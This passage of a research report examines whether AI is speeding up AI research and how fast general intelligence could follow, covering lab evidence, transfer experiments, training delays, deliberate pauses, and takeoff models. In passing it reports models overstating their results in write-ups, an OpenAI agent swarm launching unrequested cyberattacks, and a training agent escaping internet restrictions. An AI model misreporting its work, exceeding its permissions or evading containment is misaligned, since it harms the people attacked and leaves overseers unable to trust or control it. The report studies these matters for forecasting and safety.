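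The evidence from mathematics was weaker. The number of combinatorics papers on a major preprint server had doubled in six months, but that is a poor measure of their value. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which it helped find a counterexample. Solutions to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős also seem to have come faster in 2026, with a surge in those credited to AI, but METR calls this very weak evidence because their dates are approximate.

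METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area closest to AI research. It examined seven long-running records of progress, including the NanoGPT speedrun. Software improvements have raised the chess program Stockfish's rating by an average of about 50 points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, where the goal is to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, but people had made equally large improvements before. AI had set only five of the NanoGPT records.

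METR found this puzzling, since AI had done well on individual optimisation problems at little cost. People may have spent more on using AI to find security holes, or algorithms may be harder to improve. Labs may also keep their best discoveries secret, and Anthropic has deliberately made its public Fable 5 model less useful for developing leading language models. Public records could then miss much of what happens inside the labs, which would reconcile them with METR's findings at Anthropic but also make the explanation hard to test.

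### AI as a researcher on its own

AI did badly in two direct tests that gave it whole research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and their test was easier because they already knew of the human method.

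*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, found a similar weakness. They gave AI agents two research questions from other researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's progress, because AI can save researchers a lot of time even if it can't replace them. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, seven for engineering and three for choosing what to try and interpreting the results. If AI does the engineering in one week, the project takes four weeks and the researcher works 2.5 times as fast. Without the researcher, the AI might finish the engineering quickly and then draw the wrong conclusion. The researcher also catches exaggerated results, which would waste a lot of compute if the lab acted on them.

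Inventing a new training method is also much harder than most of the work that improves a model, much of which consists of small changes that add up, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. If AI let a lab make ten 5% improvements in the time it once needed for five, the total gain would rise from 28% to 63%, even if people thought of all ten.

Labs report using AI to make their own AI systems more efficient. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol launch and monitor the training of a small helper model, and the resulting changes let OpenAI's systems produce tokens over 15% more efficiently. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of the code behind Gemini by 23%, but this shortened Gemini's training by only 1% because the rest of the process took as long as before.

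The tests also don't show what the newest AI can do. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker than the models Anthropic uses internally, and a large lab can make many more attempts. But AI that can only help human researchers has a limited effect on their speed. In the ten-week example, even instant engineering would leave three weeks of human work, so researchers could work at most 3.3 times as fast. With Kwa's exponent, overall progress would then be at most about 1.9 times as fast. The split between seven weeks and three is invented, but any such split sets a limit. Getting past it would take AI that is better at choosing experiments and judging their results. METR saw some signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

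## Would rapid gains in AI research carry over to general ability?

AI that speeds up AI research needs only the abilities that help it improve algorithms. General intelligence also covers legal advice, teaching, running a business and nearly all other cognitive work. AI could become an excellent machine-learning researcher and still be a mediocre lawyer, in which case research could accelerate sharply without bringing general intelligence much closer.

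### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues' model divides AI's abilities into two kinds. *Narrow* capability helps improve algorithms, so it feeds back into research. *Broad* capability determines how useful AI is in the wider economy, and in the model it doesn't feed back into research. The research loop can therefore keep accelerating even if broad capability falls behind.

The growth of broad capability depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency rises and on how much each gain in efficiency adds to broad capability, which can be called the pass-through. Broad capability accelerates if

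strength of the research loop + change in the pass-through > 1.

The strength of the loop is the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic improvement rises when efficiency rises 1%, and the second term is the percentage by which the pass-through changes. If the pass-through is constant, the second term is zero, and broad capability accelerates whenever research does. If each gain in efficiency raises broad capability less than the last, the second term is negative.

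Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.3, so that the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 23% each time efficiency doubles. If each doubling also cuts the pass-through by 30%, broad capability grows only 0.86 times as fast as before (1.23 × 0.7), so broad progress slows even as research speeds up. Both would accelerate only if the pass-through fell by less than 19% per doubling.

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the pass-through to AI capability as a whole is roughly constant, because capability scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But those scores come from benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work, so they are weak evidence of broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect narrow acceleration to come first, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems and a lack of suitable data may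 hold AI back elsewhere. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurred, since a "narrow" acceleration could include much of mathematics and software.

### Why a spurt can stall

Uneven progress can also stop the research loop. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only the second.

| Stage | First process | Second process | Total | Overall gain |
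|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million | none |
| Second process 10 times cheaper | $50 million | $5 million | $55 million | 1.8-fold |
| Second process 100 times cheaper | $50 million | $0.5 million | $50.5 million | 1.98-fold |
| Second process 1,000 times cheaper | $50 million | $0.05 million | $50.05 million | 1.998-fold |

At the start, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once that process is 100 times cheaper, the same improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.01%, so the feedback from better algorithms to better AI almost disappears. If AI then learned to make the first process 10 times cheaper too, the total cost would fall from $50.5 million to $5.5 million, making the whole 18 times cheaper than at the start.

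At first, this spurt would look much like the start of a long acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and less with new network designs, which take many resources to test. It would therefore be useful to know which parts of the training process AI is improving, as well as how fast the whole process is improving.

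### Do abilities rise together?

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, which is the simplest reason to expect gains to spread. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard, including four that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. Among the 96 model settings with scores on all 12, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean they ranked the models identically. A model's average score on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its scores on the work-related ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that, among 156 models, one general factor explained 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks. The two studies are not fully independent, because both took their scores from the same organisation,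 Artificial Analysis.

Scores can rise together without any transfer, however. If a lab buys practice tasks in ten fields, its next model will improve in all ten, even if practice in one field doesn't help with the others. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time, the factor accounted for 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%, although the size of the drop is very uncertain.

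There are also hints that models have become more specialised. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The first group had eight models and the second had four, so a single unusual model could have produced much of the change. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis that found, separately from general capability, a pattern in which Claude models were strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics.

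General-purpose models can now do quite specialised work. In pre-release tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model the group had previously tested on three of four tests of biological knowledge (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). It also excelled at carrying out protein-design workflows and rebuilding published AI tools for biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model's successor set records in mathematics and science and can work directly in specialist software.

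One model can therefore cover many fields, but this doesn't show how it learned them. If training in mathematics also made the model better at biology, faster progress in a few fields should spread to the rest. But if OpenAI trained it separately in each field, every new one would need its own data and practice.

### Training one skill and testing another

Controlled experiments can separate the two explanations. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics, with a program checking its final answers. Another was trained on ordinary conversation, with its replies scored by a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

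| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Practising mathematics raised the coding score by 24 points, although the prompts included almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but only by 45% as much as practising conversation did on one test and 71% as much on the other. More practice on prompts with checkable answers didn't close the gap. A similar model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many of these prompts scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

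Surprisingly, practising conversation helped with mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics did. This may be because the brief training mostly brought out skills the model had already picked up in pretraining. If so, the experiment may make transfer look easier than it would be for abilities that a model doesn't yet have. The result is also limited because another AI model judged the conversations, and because being good at conversation is very different from being good at running a company.

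Whether gains carry over also depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the language model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. Some copies learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and another learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Both methods greatly improved the model's performance in mathematics. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the average score rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning but fell to 29.0 or lower with imitation.

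Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, are more pessimistic about reinforcement learning. They compared 18 open models with the same models before this training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the models had practised and fell by 3.2 points in other fields. Models trained on mathematics or code did much better at both, but their average score on medical, legal, financial and similar tasks fell by 0.3 points.

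Outside the fields they had practised, the 18 models varied widely around the averages, from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, and six improved. Their developers had used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. None improved significantly overall outside its own area, although training on knowledge-based questions helped with mathematics. With longer training on mathematics, the gap between practised and unpractised fields grew and then levelled off.

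Gains don't always carry over, even between mathematics and coding. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. Training on code generally helped a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, but it hurt a model that hadn't, partly because that model began to put its answers in the wrong format. Some apparent failures of transfer may therefore be fairly easy to fix.

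Together, the experiments suggest that gains often spread between fields with clear, step-by-step solutions, but less reliably to other fields. The experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they are only weak evidence about what would happen at a frontier lab. A lab could repeat them on a large model by leaving one field out of its post-training and measuring how much the model still improved in that field.

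### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

A gap can appear within a single field when a computer checks only part of what makes work good. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this gap in software. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for the problems in SWE-bench Verified and decided whether they would accept each one, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

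Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI by 0.68. For example, a model with a raw rate of 34% got an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this correction, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects.

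Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked, but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. METR doesn't think this proves that AI couldn't write acceptable code, since the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change. Better instructions might have prevented many of the faults.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for the speed of progress. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the comparison included only the leading models of their time. Results from successive Claude models suggest a delay more than a permanent barrier. Claude Opus 4 passed tests that its predecessor had failed, but reviewers still rejected many of its changes for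 poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, then improved mainly in code quality. The gap could be quite different for the models of late 2026.

### Judgement and long projects

Most real work has more hard-to-check parts than a small software fix. Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that even benchmarks designed to reflect economic value use tasks that are too self-contained to show that AI could automate whole jobs. A lawyer may have to work out what a client really wants, remember what happened last month and notice that the original question was the wrong one. A test that supplies a clear question and all the documents leaves out much of this work.

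Long projects also require learning along the way. Epoch AI tests this with EBR-bench, which measures whether AI improves over repeated attempts at a complex board game. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI seems to struggle with this. An AI that repeats its early mistakes will do much worse on a one-year project than its scores on one-day tasks suggest.

The evidence on judgement is more mixed. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates that AI has probably passed the average person, but not experts, in *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In AI research, judgement seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on 64% of research decisions in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues,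 2026) describes an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

But AI research may be an unusually easy place to learn judgement. A small experiment can often show within days which of two ideas was better, and AI can train on thousands of such results. A manager who chooses between two strategies may never learn how the other one would have turned out. Even mathematics has this problem. A computer can check a proof at once, but it can't check whether a new concept is worth having. Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed in an interview how it can take a century to find out whether a concept was worthwhile.

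Second Thoughts asks whether an AI that gained judgement and insight in mathematics or coding would have a head start in messier fields, and notes that it's also unclear how well people transfer these qualities between fields. If good judgement depends on general habits, such as noticing weak evidence or dropping a failing plan, practice in AI research should help elsewhere. It should help much less if judgement depends mainly on having seen thousands of similar cases.

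Physical work such as driving has been even harder for AI, but general intelligence requires only cognitive work. Limits in robotics would therefore delay it only where AI had to act in the physical world to learn.

### Could AI researchers work on the missing abilities?

A lab with thousands of capable AI researchers could tell them to make AI better at law, teaching or long projects instead of waiting for gains to spread by themselves. The researchers could write practice tasks, build graders and study why models fail.

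The most valuable target for narrow AI research systems might be better learning. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores could discover a method that lets AI learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use it. Such a method could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Learning efficiency is also fairly easy to measure. Researchers can count how many examples a model needs to master an unfamiliar game or program, so AI that is good at improving measurable things could work on it directly.

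This is probably the best argument that narrow acceleration wouldn't stay narrow for long. It depends on AI being able to make a major discovery rather than just many small improvements, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI may be slow to make one. It also depends on the method working outside the tests. A model could learn new games quickly because its training included hundreds of similar ones, and still be slow to learn an accountant's job.

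Another approach is to turn human judgement into a score. Yin and colleagues' reward model did this for conversation, and it didn't need to be large. When they replaced it with one less than half the size, the trained model scored 54.0 instead of 61.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and about the same on Arena-Hard. Once people have supplied enough good judgements, AI can practise against them using very little compute. But while people can compare two chat replies in a minute, an expert might need days to compare two business plans and could still be wrong.

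AI researchers would also have to notice when a model had learned to get higher scores without doing better work. Chan and colleagues warn that automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. Progress on judgement and other abilities without a clear score could also speed up less. Labs might widen this gap by giving their AI researchers the projects with the quickest measurable gains.

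Even a small area of slow progress could then determine how long general intelligence takes. Suppose general intelligence is five years away at the current pace, and AI researchers make progress on checkable abilities ten times as fast but don't speed up the rest. Suppose also that the two parts have to be done one after the other. If checkable abilities make up 90% of the remaining work, the wait falls to just under a year. If they make up half, it is still 2.75 years, and making progress on that half 100 times as fast, instead of ten, would save less than three more months.

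## Which steps take time however capable the AI is?

Even AI that was good at every kind of research would have to wait for some things. Data centres and chip plants take years to build. Even with the chips it already has, a lab can't test a model before training it or learn from an experiment before it has run. Steps that must happen in order cause *serial delay*, a minimum time that extra workers can't shorten.

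Suppose a lab spends three months on research and then three months training a model that uses the results. If AI makes the research ten times as fast but training still takes three months, the cycle shrinks from 6 months to 3.3, so the lab produces new models only 1.8 times as fast.

| Change | Research | Training | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | none |
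| Research 10 times as fast | 0.3 months | 3 months | 3.3 months | 1.8 times |
| Research 100 times as fast | 0.03 months | 3 months | 3.03 months | 1.98 times |
| Research 10 times as fast, training 3 times as fast | 0.3 months | 1 month | 1.3 months | 4.6 times |

Real labs keep doing research while a model trains. If research and training overlap completely, the lab can start a new run every three months. Faster research doesn't make the runs more frequent, but it lets each one start with more improvements. Serial delay mainly limits how often a better AI can join the research, and has less effect on how much better each new AI is.

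### How long should a training run last?

A longer run does more computation, but a lab that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise for a lab that wants the strongest possible model by a certain date. If the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous annual rate g, a run that starts L years before the deadline does an amount of computation proportional to

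L × e^(−gL).

The first factor rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier, on worse chips. The product is largest when L = 1/g. If the lab also has to choose its algorithms at the start, g is the sum of the rates at which chips and algorithmic efficiency improve.

Epoch AI later updated the inputs to 1.35-fold growth a year for chips and 3-fold for algorithms. These are continuous rates of 0.30 and 1.10, which sum to 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Leading labs' runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach that length around May 2027. The estimate leaves out growing budgets because labs can add newly bought chips partway through a run.

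The best length for a run falls when algorithms improve faster. With 10-fold growth a year, the same formula gives 4.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as they do at 3-fold a year, the best length would be about one month. A lab would therefore have good reason to shorten its runs during a rapid acceleration.

However, a one-month run does a third of the computation of a three-month run on the same chips, so algorithms have to become three times as efficient just to produce an equally good model. At ten times the pace of tripling every year, that improvement takes 1.2 months.

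Breakdowns also take time, but AI can already shorten some of them. In a case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days.

### Improving a model without starting again

A lab can improve a model without repeating pretraining by giving it better tools and instructions, making it cheaper to run, or training it further. Reinforcement learning alone can bring large gains, as it did for o3. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 but hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Nobody knows how far a lab could get this way before it needed a new base model.

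Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a central estimate that, without retraining, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. If full retraining is necessary, the lab also has to halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using one further doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

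Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number needed to two. The calculation also assumes that training can be spread efficiently across the lab's chips, so that half the computation takes half the time.

The 20% figure applies if AI takes over research gradually and labs shorten their training runs along the way. Forethought also modelled a sudden takeover, in which training runs are still long when software begins to improve about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before growth in the model becomes infinite. These times are useful only for comparing the scenarios.

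| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If training runs take 100 days, retraining makes the acceleration take more than three times as long but doesn't stop it. Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter or labs can make large improvements without retraining. Improvement without retraining looks more important now than in early 2025, because so much recent progress has come from post-training.

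### Experiments, tests and reviews

Experiments cause the same kind of delay on a smaller scale. An experiment that needs 1% of the compute of a three-month training run, and gets a tenth of the chips, takes about nine days. Ten such experiments take about three months if each depends on the result of the one before, however many researchers the lab has. Better researchers could save time by testing several possibilities at once.

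An Anthropic project from April 2026 tested how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. A group of Claude agents working in parallel closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. So a lab that relies on quick, small experiments may still have to wait for a slow, large one to find out whether an idea works.

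People cause delays too. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. AI can take over some of the checking. In Anthropic's test on past changes to its code, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website.

Safety checks now slow research inside the labs as well as releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a research model is made available to staff and before it is released to the public. The staff review matters more for the pace of AI research, because staff can't use a new model to help build the next one until it passes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading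 model.

Monitoring mostly takes compute rather than time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If a lab monitored all its AI researchers at that rate, the same chips could run about 17% fewer of them. Staff also have to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

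### Slowing down on purpose

Forethought's main simulation of an intelligence explosion assumes that nobody pauses to understand what the AI is doing, make it safe or assess legal risks. In 2026, labs began pausing for these reasons.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. A swarm of its AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

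On 20 September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

Together, the two pauses lasted 25 days, or 7% of a year. They probably set OpenAI back directly by less than 7% of a year's progress, since it continued smaller training runs in August. But the new security rules also delayed other research, and many projects had to wait for OpenAI to upgrade the systems they ran on.

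Between the two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, but not halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would be very valuable for safety research.

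Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Agreement in principle did not mean that Anthropic was already slowing down. ETV Bharat pointed out that when Amodei made the call, METR was examining the company and finding that its progress had doubled in speed.

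By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also published an outline for a US law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the outline includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

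In the earlier example, AI cut the cycle from 6 months to 3.3. A wait of two to three months would lengthen it again to between 5.3 and 6.3, cancelling most or all of that gain. If training took only one month, a three-month wait would more than triple the cycle, from 1.3 months to 4.3. A three-month wait would also limit AI to about four generations a year, because the time between generations could not fall below three months. The lab could continue its research with the previous model during the wait, so progress would slow but not stop.

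Other proposals would block particular models instead of limiting the pace. The FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives would let the government halt deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic's own draft bill from October would let a federal judge suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI.

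A legal speed limit would need a way to measure speed. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody has yet worked out what pacing would involve. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only estimate that the company's speed-up was between 1.3 and 3 times. A regulator could hardly enforce a limit using such an uncertain measurement. Waiting periods and limits on training compute are easier to check, but a lab could get around a compute limit by improving its algorithms.

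### Would competition cancel a slowdown?

A lab that pauses alone can delay the frontier only until a rival catches up. If the leader is three months ahead and pauses for six, the most advanced AI arrives three months late, and the leader loses its lead. This is why the 1,386 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort instead of asking their employers to slow down alone.

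In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and its best researchers. OpenAI has allowed for this pressure in its safety rules since 2025, stating that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Competition between countries makes it harder to slow AI development. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, says China might go ahead if the United States stopped. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a mathematical model of such a race. In one outcome, both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other won't. In another, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Having fewer chips doesn't stop the follower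 from racing, but coming to see a catastrophe as worse does.

Checking an agreement would also be difficult. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. From outside, a data centre training a new AI looks much like one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the labs could tell the difference, but rival governments would have to let them in.

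Coordination among American companies looks more achievable. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Mowshowitz argued that after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic could hold back its own strongest models for a while because its lead was in less danger. One company's delay can therefore make it easier for the next to delay. But competitors may need the government's permission to agree on a slower pace, because antitrust law restricts such agreements.

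A slowdown in the United States might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This would make a pause more effective than the simple catch-up calculation suggests. If a follower three months behind needs six months to catch up because it has less to copy, a six-month pause by the leader delays the frontier by the full six months.

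## How long do models and forecasters expect the step to take?

Some forecasts give a length of time, such as three years from AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. Most give a date, which also depends on when the step begins, so two people can expect it to take equally long and still name dates ten years apart. The main models' estimates of its length range from less than a year to about seven years, partly because each model uses different start and end points.

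### Davidson's model, step by step

Davidson's 2023 model starts from the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. His best guess, a factor of 10,000, came from several rough comparisons, which the blog Astral Codex Ten describes. An earlier study based on the human brain had estimated that human-level AI would take about 10³⁵ FLOP to train with the methods of 2020. The leading models had used about 10²⁴, and Davidson thought AI would need at least 1,000 times that much before it could do 20% of tasks. That left a gap of at most eight or nine powers of ten.

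Other comparisons suggested a smaller gap. People differ greatly in which jobs they can do, but their brains differ in size by much less than tenfold, so the gap could be less than one power of ten. However, AI's strengths and weaknesses are unlike a person's, so this comparison is a poor guide. The step from 20% of tasks to all of them looks bigger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was about two powers of ten.

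Three feedback loops help close the gap. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs. AI also does part of the research on algorithms, so their efficiency rises faster. It does part of the research on chips too, so each dollar buys more computing power. All three raise effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks and strengthens the loops. Davidson modelled the first loop as a sudden "wake-up", after which spending grows about as fast as wartime spending on munitions or the chip industry's quickest past expansions.

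The software loop becomes very strong near the end because many copies of the AI can do the research. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, one doubling takes 40,000 years of work. By the time general intelligence arrives, a doubling might be 100 times harder and take 4 million years of work. But if training that AI took 10³² FLOP over four months, a tenth of the training chips could then run about 100 million copies, which would do that work in about two weeks. Davidson put the time at roughly a month.

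Two settings weaken the loops: a penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and ρ, which measures how badly the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. Davidson set ρ at −0.5, a fairly severe bottleneck. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he notes that even unlimited AI labour would raise economic output only about fourfold until technology improved or people built more equipment.

The simulation repeatedly draws values for 16 main inputs and about 50 others and calculates the outcome. The median time for AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% is about three years. Effective compute would have to grow about 24-fold a year on average to cover a 10,000-fold gap in 2.9 years. At that rate, a 10-fold gap would take less than nine months and a 100-million-fold gap nearly six years. The true spread is wider because the growth rate is also uncertain. Davidson expected AI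 to become far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks 1 to 12 months after it could do 100% of tasks.

The predicted date of general intelligence depends heavily on how much compute it requires, but the final burst of progress appears under a wider range of assumptions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the burst disappears only if the model assumes a very strong penalty for parallel work, a very strong bottleneck, or cautious values for many inputs at once.

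A fast takeoff can mean that general intelligence arrives later. If the compute needed for general intelligence is fixed, a small gap between that amount and the compute needed for 20% of tasks means that AI reaches 20% late and has little time to speed up research. With a large gap, useful AI appears early and speeds up research for years.

### What has changed since 2023

Davidson expected investment in AI to surge around 2034, but it was already surging by 2026. Algorithms have also improved faster than he assumed. He thought their efficiency was doubling about once a year, while more recent estimates range from 3-fold to 10-fold a year.

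Updating the figures for compute and algorithms in Davidson's model moves its date for general intelligence from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The length of takeoff changes less. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 10-fold, a 10,000-fold gap takes 2.4 years to close even if AI gives researchers no further help. If efficiency grows only 3-fold, it takes 3.4 years.

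The example with 100 million copies is out of date. It gets so many copies by assuming an enormous training run and then using the same chips to run the AI. If training a general intelligence took only 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, the same calculation would give only about 100 copies, unless each copy needed far less compute to run than Davidson assumed. Today's models do need much less, so estimates based on how many chips they actually use are a better guide to the size of an AI workforce.

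Davidson has also become less worried about bottlenecks. But the input that most affects the length of takeoff, the 10,000-fold gap, is still a guess.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might develop. In its scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later because they also thought that progress might take much longer. Readers often took the scenario as a prediction for 2027.

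The forecast behind the scenario assumed that AI's boost to research would keep doubling, and that each doubling would take about 70% as long as the one before, even without more computing power. If the first doubling took three months, the first five would take just over eight months in total.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

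The forecasters replaced their forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures model, which has three stages. In the first, AI becomes an *automated coder*, able to replace a lab's entire coding staff. In the second, it becomes a *superhuman AI researcher*, whose *research taste* (its judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them) matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers, surpassing the top experts in virtually every field on the way to superintelligence.

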